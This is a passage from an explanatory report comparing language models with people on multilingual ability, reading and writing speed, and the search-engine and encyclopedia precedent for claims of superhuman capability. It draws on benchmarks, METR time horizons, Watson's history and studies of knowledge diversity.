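Before chatbot training, the best model was the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, which is small by current standards. It chose correctly about 98% of the time across the 45 languages in the top two groups. The bottom group includes Gothic and Hittite, which have no native speakers left, so some of the low scores in that group don't mean that models do worse than any living person.

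Chatbot training made the scores worse, probably because most of it uses a few major languages. Models also did worse when asked outright which sentence was correct. Before chatbot training, they averaged 70% across all languages on this question, compared with 82% when Chen and Jumelet compared the probabilities the models gave the sentences. People have a milder form of this problem, since many fluent speakers cannot explain the rules they follow. The test covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, so it shows that a model has learned an important part of a language's grammar but gives little evidence of whether the model's sentences sound natural.

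### Knowing a fact in one language and missing it in another

A person who speaks Spanish and German needs to learn only once that aspirin thins the blood. Models also share knowledge between languages, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. A model uses the same weights for every language, and training tends to produce similar internal patterns for sentences with similar meanings. What a model learns from English medical text can help it answer a question in Thai, even if its Thai training text never covered the subject. Transfer is a large part of why a model can be useful in a language that made up a tiny share of its training data.

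Some models answer medical questions nearly as well in Thai, Swahili and Zulu as in better-resourced languages. *HealMed* (2026) describes 1,000 medical examples in each of nine languages. Medical experts checked and corrected the translations. On questions with fixed answers, five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 79% and 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, which was 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points below their scores in the other six languages. Open-weight and specialised medical models had much larger gaps, and across all 14 models the average score in Zulu was 29 points below the score in English.

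The small gaps for the best models may be partly due to the translations. Correcting the machine translations moved scores by an average of 4 to 6 points in the three lower-resource languages, sometimes up and sometimes down. A gap of 2 to 5 points is no bigger than that, so it is weak evidence that these models have less medical knowledge in Swahili than in English.

Knowledge transfers much less well between languages when the facts are obscure. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 with questions about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. For example, a model might have learned about a local building from Japanese text and be asked about it in German. The models often failed to answer even when they could produce the fact in another way.

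The most effective single-answer method had the model consider where the fact probably came from, choose a language on that basis, reason in that language, and translate the answer back. This raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. Reasoning in English raised it by 9 points and reasoning in the language of the question by only 6, so most of the 15-point gain came from the change of language, not the extra reasoning. The models were slightly more accurate when they chose the language themselves (53.1%) than when the researchers told them which language the article was in (51.0%).

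A likely explanation is that training stores a fact along with the wording that surrounded it. A model can miss a fact when the question reverses it, and changing the language alters the wording much more. A question in German may contain too few of the patterns that lead to a fact learned in Japanese, and translating the question into Japanese restores them. Models don't reliably do this unprompted. Skorobogat and colleagues found that the models they examined almost always reason in English, whatever the language of the question.

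The problem also affects general facts. In a second test, Diskind and colleagues asked about subjects with Wikipedia articles in all 13 of the test's languages, and choosing a language raised accuracy by 16 points. So a model can miss a fact in a language even though its training text in that language probably covered it.

Multiplying a model's languages by its fields of knowledge would therefore overstate its breadth. A model that does well on AA-Omniscience in English would probably score lower on the same questions in Hungarian, and much lower in Guarani. Mukherjee and colleagues saw a related effect when seven copies of one model answered MMLU questions together. The group got 75.0% right when every copy worked in English and 67.5% when they worked in different languages, though some of the drop may come from the copies misunderstanding one another.

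### Learning Kalamang from a book

Models can also work in a language that was almost absent from their training text if they are given a textbook. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers, in the Indonesian part of New Guinea, and barely appears online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a Kalamang word list, a small set of translated sentences and material from a linguist's grammar of the language, then asked them to translate new sentences.

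On a measure of overlap with a reference translation, the best model of the time scored 44.7 out of 100 translating from Kalamang into English and 45.8 translating from English into Kalamang. A person who learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole grammar book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

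Seth Aycock and colleagues separated a grammar book's explanations from its translated example sentences to test which helped a language model translate (*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, 2024). Almost all of the improvement came from the examples. A conventional translation model trained on the examples did about as well as a language model given the whole book.

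The result is still impressive, because the model had only a few hundred examples to learn from. But it seems to have relied on matching words and phrases, while a human student would also use the book's explanations of grammar, such as how Kalamang verbs mark negation. The model can also translate Kalamang only while the book is in its prompt, so the experiment doesn't add a language to the ones it knows from its weights.

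### Comparing like with like

The tests of people mostly involve speech, and the tests of models involve text. The levels match only roughly.

| Level | Best evidence for one person | Best evidence for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Producing something in the language | 60 to 72 languages (historical estimates) | 140 languages |
| Recognising correct grammar | No comparable count | About 98% correct across 45 languages |
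| Translating whole passages | 14 languages, professionally | 24 languages, adequately |
| Conversing with native speakers | 19 languages for ten minutes each, or 42 for two hours each | No comparable count |
| "Speaking" in Hale's sense | 3 languages | No comparable count |

Models are clearly ahead at the lowest level. A detector confirmed Claude Opus 4.6's sentences in about twice as many languages as Mezzofanti knew by even the most generous estimate. Models are also ahead on adequate written translation, although a professional such as Cansdale presumably works to a higher standard than a pass mark of 80.

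The claim that models beat every polyglot depends mostly on conversation, for which the evidence is indirect. To surpass Janulus, a model would need to hold a sensible two-hour conversation in at least 43 languages. A small open-weight model already has a good command of grammatical agreement in 45, and much larger models write stories and hold practice dialogues in most of 203. The best current models could therefore very likely do it in writing. It would be simple enough to test this directly by having native speakers of 50 or 60 languages each chat with the model for two hours and judge it as they would a foreigner. Ikonomou's definition also requires the model to follow a soap opera, which none of these tests covers.

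Hale's standard is harder to apply to a model, because it is unclear what would count as knowing all the cultural implications of Warlpiri. Results on informal language suggest that models are weaker at this kind of cultural knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash passed on 80% of slang and colloquial texts, compared with 87% overall, and the average for all the models in that experiment was 31%.

Native speakers are a much stronger baseline than polyglots, because the model is compared with a different person in each language, much like comparing it with the best specialist in each field. Native speakers would almost certainly beat current models at writing and everyday understanding in Quechua and Guarani, where the best model failed on most round trips, and probably in Hausa and Amharic. They should also win in most of the living languages in Chen and Jumelet's bottom group, where models were not far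 above chance at choosing the right verb ending, a trivial task for a native speaker. They would presumably also win in most of the world's 7,000 or so languages, which have too little text for anyone to build these tests. In English, Spanish or German, ordinary native speakers have no obvious advantage in careful prose, but they still have one, mainly in slang, jokes and local usage.

Whether models do better than native speakers in Zulu depends on the task. *HealMed* tested ten models, eight of them open-weight or specialised, on free-form answers to medical questions. Of the Zulu answers, 53% had major fluency problems and 31% used the wrong language or mixed languages. Few native speakers would write like that, but most have no medical training and would be far worse than the best models at choosing the right diagnosis in Zulu.

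## How fast models read and write compared with people

Speed is the easiest of the three advantages to measure, but the result can change by a factor of more than 100 depending on which part of the work is timed. A model reads a prompt much faster than it generates text. It may also generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer begins, so the time it needs to finish a task correctly has to be measured separately. The largest claimed speeds are totals for many copies running at once, and are a poor guide to how fast one copy works.

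### How fast people read, speak and type

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. They read fiction at 260, because it has shorter words, and the average for reading aloud was 183. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. The fastest speed at which a laboratory has confirmed comprehension is about 800 words a minute, according to *Does reading speed matter?*, and this was with the words flashing up one after another in the same place so that the reader's eyes did not have to move.

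*A Lingering Question Addressed* puts silent reading at almost twice the speed of typical speech, which implies that people speak at roughly 150 words a minute. Listeners can follow recordings at up to 275 words a minute with little loss of comprehension. Most people type more slowly than they speak, at perhaps 50 words a minute, though a very fast typist can reach 120.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister looked at a much wider range of activities. They found that typing, movement, perception and memory all run at around 10 bits a second, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. Their figure counts only information that changes the outcome of the task. A typist's choice of key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not.

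A fast typist who writes 120 words a minute produces about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. By the same method, a model that writes 4,500 words a minute produces about 375 bits a second.

This comparison has serious weaknesses. The human figure depends on what counts as the outcome. A transcript of a conversation, for example, leaves out tone of voice, which may matter more to the listener than the words. The figure also excludes much of the brain's work, such as controlling the typist's posture. Bits measure how unpredictable a text is, not whether it is true or useful, so a program that printed random letters at the same speed would score higher than the model.

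Zheng and Meister's estimate is more useful for showing what limits people's writing speed. They joke that typing through a brain implant with a great many channels may eventually be about as fast as making a phone call. If they are right, better keyboards or implants would not make people write much faster, because deciding what to write is the slow part.

### Why a model reads faster than it writes

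Each layer of a model can process all the tokens of a document at the same time, but the model has to write its answer one token at a time. Writing is slow mainly because the processor has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token. Suppose a model has 40 billion one-byte weights and uses all of them for every token. Each new token then requires moving 40 gigabytes. If the memory can deliver 8 terabytes a second, the model can write at most 200 tokens a second, however quickly the processor does arithmetic. To read a 10,000-token document, the processor can fetch the same 40 gigabytes once and apply them to all the tokens.

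By Patel's figure, a model takes about 10 seconds to read and discuss a long book. If the book has 100,000 words, that is 600,000 words a minute, or about 2,500 times Brysbaert's average for people. A person reading at that average would need about seven hours to finish the book.

The advantage shrinks somewhat for very long prompts. In the standard design, the network compares each token with every earlier one, so ten times as much text means about a hundred times as many comparisons. Epoch AI found that this effect on delay was much smaller for Claude Sonnet and Opus than for OpenAI's GPT models. The GPT-5.6 models accept 1.05 million tokens, but by default OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, condenses the conversation before it reaches 272,000.

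### How developers speed up writing

The most direct remedy is faster memory. The chip company Cerebras puts memory on the same piece of silicon as the processing units and runs Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, at 981 tokens a second. That is 6.7 times as fast as the next-best cloud service using graphics processors, according to *Fastest AI in 2026* (2026), a page from the software company Fast.io.

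Speculative decoding, in which a small network drafts tokens for the large one to check, as with Beam, gets more out of each pass. The large network keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and supplies the next token itself. If the large network accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the draft has k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a).

If a small network drafts four tokens at a time and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, the large network produces about 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one. The standard method doesn't affect the quality of the text, because the large network checks each drafted token and replaces any it rejects. The speedup is greatest for predictable text, where the small network's guesses are usually right.

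Diffusion models start with a rough version of a whole block of text and refine all of it over several passes, rather than writing from left to right. A 100-token block that needs ten passes this way would need 100 if written one token at a time. Inception Labs reported 1,009 tokens a second for its diffusion model Mercury 2. Artificial Analysis measured between 789 and 886, after an average wait of 2.9 seconds for the first token.

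Customers can sometimes choose a faster version of the same model. Claude Opus 5 normally writes 52.8 tokens a second, and its fast mode is about 2.5 times as fast, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

### Output speed with and without the thinking

At 100 tokens a second and three quarters of a word per token, a model writes 4,500 words a minute. That is about 30 times as fast as people speak and 19 times as fast as they read, so a user cannot keep up with the text as it appears.

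Many current models first generate reasoning that the user does not see. Suppose the same model spends 20,000 tokens on reasoning before a 500-token answer. It generates 20,500 tokens in all, which takes 205 seconds, and the user receives 375 words. The effective rate is about 110 words a minute, slower than speech. In general, if a model generates r tokens a second and uses h hidden tokens for an answer of n tokens, its effective rate in words a minute is

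45r × n / (n + h).

A model that generates 100 tokens a second delivers its answer more slowly than a person speaking at 150 words a minute if it generates more than 29 hidden tokens for each token of the answer.

The table uses speeds from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* as it stood before Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026. The words per minute are converted from those speeds. The last two columns cover a 500-token answer, including the wait before it starts. "Max", "high" and "medium" are settings for how much a model reasons.

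| Model | Tokens a second | Words a minute once the answer starts | Seconds for the whole answer | Words a minute overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 4,200 | 633 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | 3,000 | 356 | 63 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 89 | 4,000 | 158 | 143 |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 51 | 2,300 | 18 | 1,260 |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,178 | 53,000 | 4 | 5,600 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 71,000 | 0.9 | 25,000 |

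The top three models in the table took longer to deliver 375 words than a person speaking at 150 words a minute would need to say them. But a person would also need time to think about a hard question before answering, so a fair comparison includes that time. If Opus 5.5 reasons at the same speed as it answers, it generates about 59,000 tokens, or 44,000 words, during its wait of more than ten minutes, which is more than anyone could write or even read in that time.

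Users can avoid most of this delay. On Artificial Analysis' overall ability index, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 at its maximum setting and 52 at medium, where it answered about 20 times as fast. At medium, it is therefore nearly as capable and still writes eight times as fast as people speak. Among the fastest models, Mercury 2.5 and Celeris-1 had no overall score, and the fastest model with a score, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, wrote 428 tokens a second but scored only 14.

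Exact waits are only rough guides because they vary a lot. Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting took 627 seconds to start answering in the earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, but 337 seconds in a later one. The definition of output speed has also changed. Under Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, it now includes reasoning tokens and the wait for the first token, but not the time tools take to run.

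### Finishing a day's work

A model with a high output speed can still take a long time to finish a task if it needs many more tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* therefore also gives the average time per task on the company's index, which covers office work, programming and science. GPT-6 Luna at its low setting was the quickest, at 0.6 minutes, but it scored only 10 on the index. GPT-6.2 Astra took about 14 minutes at its maximum setting, and Claude Fable 5.2, the highest scorer, took about 42. Artificial Analysis does not publish times for people on the same tasks, so these figures cannot show how much faster the models are than a person.

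*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished physics research problems, collected from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to cosmology. Each has an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. Without AI, a world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical one in about a day or less. One problem, about a type of black hole, requires adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four. It took one of the people who published the original calculation about a day, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few others able to solve it would have needed several days.

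GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with no human help, for an average of $2.33 each. It could search the web, write programs and run them. Several of its answers looked wrong until the specialists found errors in their own solutions. The one problem it missed was to work out what equation had produced a curve, and no other model solved it either.

Chandra and colleagues do not report how long the models took, but they stopped each attempt after eight hours, except for a linked set of four problems that shared 20 hours. Astra therefore needed at most about a working day for nearly every problem, and it was probably much faster on most of them. It wrote about 18,400 tokens per problem, which would take less than five minutes at 67 tokens a second.

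That estimate leaves out the time Astra spent reading and waiting for its programs to run. The reading was probably quick. The new material came to about 59,000 tokens per problem, which would take a person around three hours to read if it were ordinary prose. The programs may have taken longer, since one problem requires a three-dimensional simulation of a fluid flowing over a plate, and each model had only two virtual processors. Even if Astra needed an hour in total, it was eight times as fast as an expert who needs eight hours.

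The same test shows why tokens per second can be a misleading measure of speed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash generates text about two and a half times as fast as Astra, but it wrote about 460,000 tokens per problem, 25 times as many as Astra. At the speeds Artificial Analysis measured, that would have taken about 46 minutes per problem. Astra solved far more of the 50 problems than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27, and probably took about a tenth of the time.

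Broad knowledge also saves time. When Chandra and colleagues blocked web search, Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems, many of which depend on formulas from research papers. It solved 49 with search, but they ran each model only once, so the difference could be chance. They conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. A human expert would first have to find and study the relevant papers, especially outside their own specialty. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

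### What a time horizon measures

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. People often cite this measure as if it described the model's speed, but it is based on how long people take. METR timed people with relevant expertise doing the tasks, estimated how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer for people, and found the length at which the rate reaches 50%.

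AXRP's *47* (2026) introduces METR researcher David Rein with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, to which METR gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure measures how long the tasks take people, so it would be the same whether the model took ten minutes or ten hours. Calculating the model's speed advantage would require dividing the human time by the model's time, which the horizon does not include.

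Horizons have grown quickly. According to METR (2026), most tasks in its original set took human contractors eight hours or less, so it needed longer ones for newer models. In November 2026, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. Longer horizons make speed more valuable, because a model that works quickly can now save a person days instead of minutes.

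A 50% success rate limits how much time a model saves. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the model needs two attempts on average. The second attempt adds only minutes if the model works that quickly and the user can easily tell whether an attempt has worked. But if a person needs three hours to check each attempt, checking two takes six hours, however fast the model is.

### Many copies at once

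Running many copies raises total output without making any one answer arrive sooner. Writing is slow because the processor has to fetch the model's weights for each token, but it can use the same fetch to serve many users. In the example with 40 billion weights, the processor fetches 40 gigabytes to produce one token for one user, and can produce the next token for 99 other users in little extra time. Each user still receives at most 200 tokens a second, but the whole system can produce 20,000. That is 900,000 words a minute, as much as 6,000 people talking at once. The number of users is limited because the system also has to store information about each conversation.

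Steinhardt's forecast of 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months relies on the same effect. That much work would take 9 million people 2.4 months, or 1.8 million copies of a model if each works five times as fast as a person. Only the fivefold speed would fit Bostrom's idea of a speed superintelligence.

A large workforce is a more natural comparison for a million copies of a model than one person is, because organisations can add people too. Copies are quicker to add and all start with the same broad knowledge, but they also have the same gaps. If a model never learned when a certain town was founded, asking a million copies will not help, whereas a million people might include a resident who knows. Copies are most useful when the work divides into separate pieces. A hundred copies could attempt a hundred physics problems in the time the slowest attempt takes, but they could not write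 a proof a hundred times as fast if each step depends on the one before.

### When faster work does not speed up the whole project

The parts of a project that a model does not speed up limit how much sooner the project ends. If a model does a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. Suppose a model does 80% of the work 100 times as fast. The project then finishes only 4.8 times as fast, because the remaining 20% takes as long as ever. Making the model infinitely fast would raise this to just 5.

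A model that does a day's calculation in five minutes may save a physicist only a day on a project that takes a year, because research has many other slow parts. Chandra and colleagues point out that in theoretical physics, a calculation with a checkable answer comes late. Physicists first have to construct a theory, choose a question about it and turn that question into something they can calculate. In the team's experience, current models are also poor at switching to an easier and equally interesting problem when the original one proves too hard, though the team acknowledges that it cannot quantify this.

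*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, which in a 40-hour week would allow about 1.2 times as much work. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% that it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. The survey measures what scientists believe, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. But a growing backlog is consistent with AI helping people think of hypotheses faster than they can test them.

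In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. AI development should be one of the easier fields to speed up, since much of the work is programming, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If people have to take part in nearly every change, their available time limits the pace, and a model that writes code ten times as fast will be idle most of the time.

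Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, seemed more impressed a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both accounts could be true if AI contributed a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed, or if its effect grew during the autumn. The October report uses an index that the lab tracks over time, so it is better evidence of the pace of progress than a general remark in an interview, but it describes an earlier period.

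## Search engines and encyclopedias as a precedent

People had tools that covered more subjects than anyone could learn, in more languages and at greater speed, long before ChatGPT. That history supplies a common argument against calling language models superhuman:

1. A search engine or Wikipedia covers more fields and languages than any person, and responds faster.
2. Nobody calls a search engine or an encyclopedia superhumanly capable.
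3. Language models have the same advantages over people.
4. So these advantages do not show that language models are superhumanly capable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that covering many fields does not guarantee capability. But the conclusion is modest, because even if every premise is true, models could be superhumanly capable for some other reason. Similarly, a phone book holds more names than anyone can remember and has no intelligence, but a person who remembers thousands of names may still be intelligent.

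### How much the older tools cover

Wikipedia has more than 68 million articles in 348 active editions, including 7.3 million in English. Google says its search index covers hundreds of billions of web pages and takes up more than 100 million gigabytes. That is about 400,000 times the estimated capacity of a trillion-parameter model, although the index contains a lot of repetition and the estimate for the model covers only facts. Google returns results in a fraction of a second. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025), it was handling more than 5 trillion searches a year by early 2025, which is about 160,000 every second.

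Search engines and encyclopedias beat both people and current language models on coverage and speed. A detector confirmed Claude Opus 4.6's sentences in 140 languages, and Wikipedia has more than twice that many language editions. GPT-6 Astra took about six minutes to answer at its maximum setting. If broad coverage and quick responses were enough for superhuman capability, Google Search would qualify more clearly than Claude.

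Wikipedia's language editions are separate encyclopedias with separate volunteers, so their coverage differs widely. The Zulu edition has about 13,000 articles and 43 active users, and the English one has 550 times as many articles. A reader who knows only Zulu therefore has a small encyclopedia, whereas the best language models answered a set of medical questions almost as well in Zulu as in better-resourced languages.

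The same problem affects fields, because breadth depends on reaching a set level in each one. Given the AA-Omniscience question about the heating value of coal coke, a traditional search engine returns a list of pages, one of which may contain the right table. Someone still has to open it and find the figure. Without that person the engine would score close to zero on the test, however large its index, and even people with web access get most of the questions wrong on the science exam GPQA. (Google now puts text from a language model above many of its results, so the argument really concerns the list of links underneath.)

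Some people do call such tools superhuman. The Google DeepMind scale rates AlphaFold as Superhuman, and a search engine would earn the same rating for the single task of finding pages that contain a given phrase. Bostrom was willing to call an enlarged version of Watson weakly superintelligent. But people don't call a search engine superhuman at law just because it can find every statute, and they have good reason not to, since the engine leaves most of the legal work to its user.

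### What the user supplies

Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit because of a carpet stain, and the tenant turns to a search engine. Its crawlers have already followed links from page to page and recorded the words on each page in an index. The engine looks up the tenant's search terms in this index and ranks the matching pages.

The tenant has to do the rest, and may first have to learn that lawyers call ordinary damage "wear and tear", because a search for "old stain unfair" will probably find worse pages. They then choose between a government site and a letting agent's blog, work out which rules apply to their lease, check those rules against the age of the carpet, and write to the landlord. A tenant who does this badly will lose the deposit despite having access to the whole web.

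A current language model can do most of these steps. The tenant describes the carpet in their own words, and the model supplies the legal term, applies the rule to the dates and drafts the letter. Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that queries in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, are about three times as long as traditional ones. This is consistent with people handing over more of the problem, although they may simply be chattier with a chatbot.

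The change is least clearly an improvement when it comes to judging sources. On a page of search results, the tenant can see that one link leads to a government site and another to a company with something to sell. A model that answers from its weights combines information from both kinds of source without separating them, so the tenant has to trust the answer or go back to searching.

### Watson, between the search engine and the chatbot

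IBM's Watson took over some of the steps that search engines leave to the user. Researchers under David Ferrucci built it to answer questions in ordinary English, and in 2011 it beat the *Jeopardy!* champions Brad Rutter and Ken Jennings and won the first prize of $1 million. It ran on 2,880 processor threads with 16 terabytes of memory and had no internet connection during the game.

Watson first worked out what type of answer a clue required, such as a person or a city. It then turned the clue into searches of its stored documents and collected possible answers from the passages it found. Many small programs scored each candidate on different evidence, such as whether it was the right type, whether the dates fitted, and how closely a passage matched the clue's wording. A statistical model trained on old *Jeopardy!* questions combined these scores into a level of confidence, and Watson pressed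 the buzzer only if its confidence in the best candidate passed a threshold.

Watson formed its own queries, weighed its own evidence and determined when not to answer. The method could still produce mistakes that no human champion would make. In the final round of the first game, when every contestant had to answer, Watson answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". Watson treated whether an answer was the right type of thing as only one piece of evidence among many, so other scores could outweigh it.

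| Step | Search engine | Watson on *Jeopardy!* | Current language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the query | User | Machine | Machine |
| Finding relevant text or facts | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Judging the evidence | Mostly the user | Machine | Machine, with checks by the user |
| Combining it into an explanation | User | Not required | Machine |
| Applying it to a particular case | User | Not required | Machine, if the user describes the case |
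| Choosing the problem and acting on the result | User | Not required | Mostly the user |

IBM then tried to move Watson into work that needed the abilities in the lower rows of the table, most prominently cancer treatment. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on an adviser for cancer doctors and shelved the project before it reached routine care. Internal IBM documents that became public in 2018 described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from another product, Watson for Oncology, which had been trained partly on invented patient cases. In 2022 IBM sold its Watson health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

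This is good evidence that beating the best human players at general knowledge does not make a system useful to a cancer doctor. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer that somebody has already written down, while a patient's notes are full of abbreviations and gaps, and specialists may disagree about the right treatment. But not every failure came from the gap between recall and competence, because the medical products were largely new systems under an old name, and MD Anderson's project also suffered from a change of medical records software. The precedent is weaker still for language models, because Google's medical model did better than primary care doctors on most measures in simulated consultations, which are much closer to medical work than a quiz.

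### The model as a database

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) proposed treating language models as stores of facts. It compared them with knowledge bases, which hold facts as triples like those in GPTKB. Building a knowledge base takes several programs and usually a fixed list of relations. A language model needs neither because it can learn from raw text and accept a question about any relation.

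"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" (2019) tested BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words, with sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". On about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, the first guess of the larger version, which had 340 million parameters, was right 32.3% of the time on average. A knowledge base built for the paper by an automatic extraction program scored 33.8%, even though the program received sentences known to state the facts and generous help with matching names.

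BERT did best where each subject has one answer and each answer one subject, as with countries and capitals, and got 74.5% of those right. It got only 24.3% right where a subject could have several answers and an answer several subjects. Its wrong answers were usually still the right kind of thing. For example, when asked where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, it ranked Rome just ahead of the correct answer, Florence.

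BERT was more accurate when the answer had appeared often in its training text, but the frequency of the subject had no such effect. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might have learned which names tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences, a reasonable worry about a system that only filled in missing words. The comparison with a database fitted BERT well and is still a fair description of what closed-book tests measure, but it leaves out current models' ability to do tasks such as drafting the tenant's letter.

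### Models as cultural technologies

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans develop this precedent most fully in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They argue that models belong with writing, print, libraries and internet search, which let people use information that others have gathered, and that it is a mistake to see models as intelligent agents. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter enters "a technically mediated relationship with thousands of earlier job applicants".

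Language models have also been compared with markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses a huge number of facts about production and demand into one number, which buyers can use without knowing those facts. Much is lost, but the summary is useful because it is so simple. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as social technology*, call such a summary a coarse-graining, and describe language models as "no more than coarse-grainings" of their training text, with some later processing. They add that models are also "no less", and that it is astonishing to have a representation of whole bodies of culture that people can use through ordinary language. Shalizi (2025) is blunter, calling models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

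Farrell and colleagues distinguish agents from technologies on the grounds that people and other animals, unlike libraries, act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence arrives, and set themselves new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do this one day, but argue that making language models larger will not achieve it. They consider hallucination a permanent problem because models "have no conception of truth and falsity".

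That last claim looks too strong. The work on Arabic facts found internal signs of whether a model knows an answer. These signs don't amount to a concept of truth, but a library catalogue has nothing comparable.

A better reply to the whole position is that retrieval cannot supply an answer nobody has published. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the unpublished physics problems it was given, even with web search blocked. A search engine could have found papers with relevant formulas, but a physicist would still have had to solve the problems. Farrell and colleagues concede part of this when they write that models reorganise and reconstruct information in ways that catalogues, search and Wikipedia do not. They also expect that models may find patterns across human knowledge that no individual could see, and AI systems have since contributed to new discoveries.

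Defenders of the cultural-technology view can answer that physicists chose those problems and wrote them down in a form with a checkable answer. That is true, but it matters more for whether a model is an agent than for whether it is capable. A junior researcher who solves every problem a supervisor sets is highly capable, even if the supervisor always chooses the problems. Learning from other people's writing doesn't count against a model either, since physicists do the same.

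The view that models are cultural technologies may not conflict with calling them superhuman. No individual could set the price of wheat as well as a market that draws on millions of buyers and sellers. If models resemble markets, they could exceed any one person in much the same way. This is close to what Bostrom meant by a collective superintelligence. Farrell and colleagues say that thinking of models as cultural technologies raises their potential impact.

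The argument from search engines is therefore weakest in its claim that models have "the same advantages". Models share the older tools' coverage, but they also do much of the work that those tools leave to people. The precedent shows that the number of fields and languages a model covers is not enough to establish superhuman capability. It does not rebut arguments based on finished work, such as the physics solutions.

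### A wide range of topics, a narrow range of claims

Search still has the advantage of offering varied sources, which ordinary exams don't measure. Forty web pages about the Berlin Wall have many authors, who emphasise different things, while a chatbot may make much the same points each time someone asks. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measured how much chatbot answers vary by giving 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics. The topics ranged from democracy and nuclear weapons to historical events and public figures in 12 countries.

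The models gave 1.7 million responses. Another model split these into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped claims that meant the same thing. If pᵢ is the share of claims that belong to group i, the diversity score is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The formula, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat, gives the effective number of different claims. Four equally common claims score 4. If one of the four makes up 85% of the total and the others 5% each, the score is 1.8, because a reader would mostly see the same claim. Small samples can miss rare claims, especially when the source is varied, so the team trimmed the samples until each covered about the same estimated share of what its source would produce.

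For comparison, the team typed each topic into Google and took up to 40 of the top pages. Search had an average diversity score of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Search was therefore at least 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, and the gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages covered less of its source than the models' samples did of theirs. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was 18.7% less varied than search, but the correct figure from these scores is 15.7%.

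Diversity had nevertheless risen over three years in every model family except Qwen, with the largest increases in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Giving models web pages to draw on raised the average diversity score from about 940, when they answered from their weights alone, to about 1,600. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect this is because larger models memorise more and so settle on the same wording and points.

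Another possible reason is that the score does not depend on whether a claim is true. A small model that invents a different birthplace for a politician each time would look more diverse than a large one that always gives the right town. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity has to be considered alongside accuracy. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) avoids much of this problem by defining diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model offers. In the two domains tested, leading models often repeated a few standard answers where many were valid.

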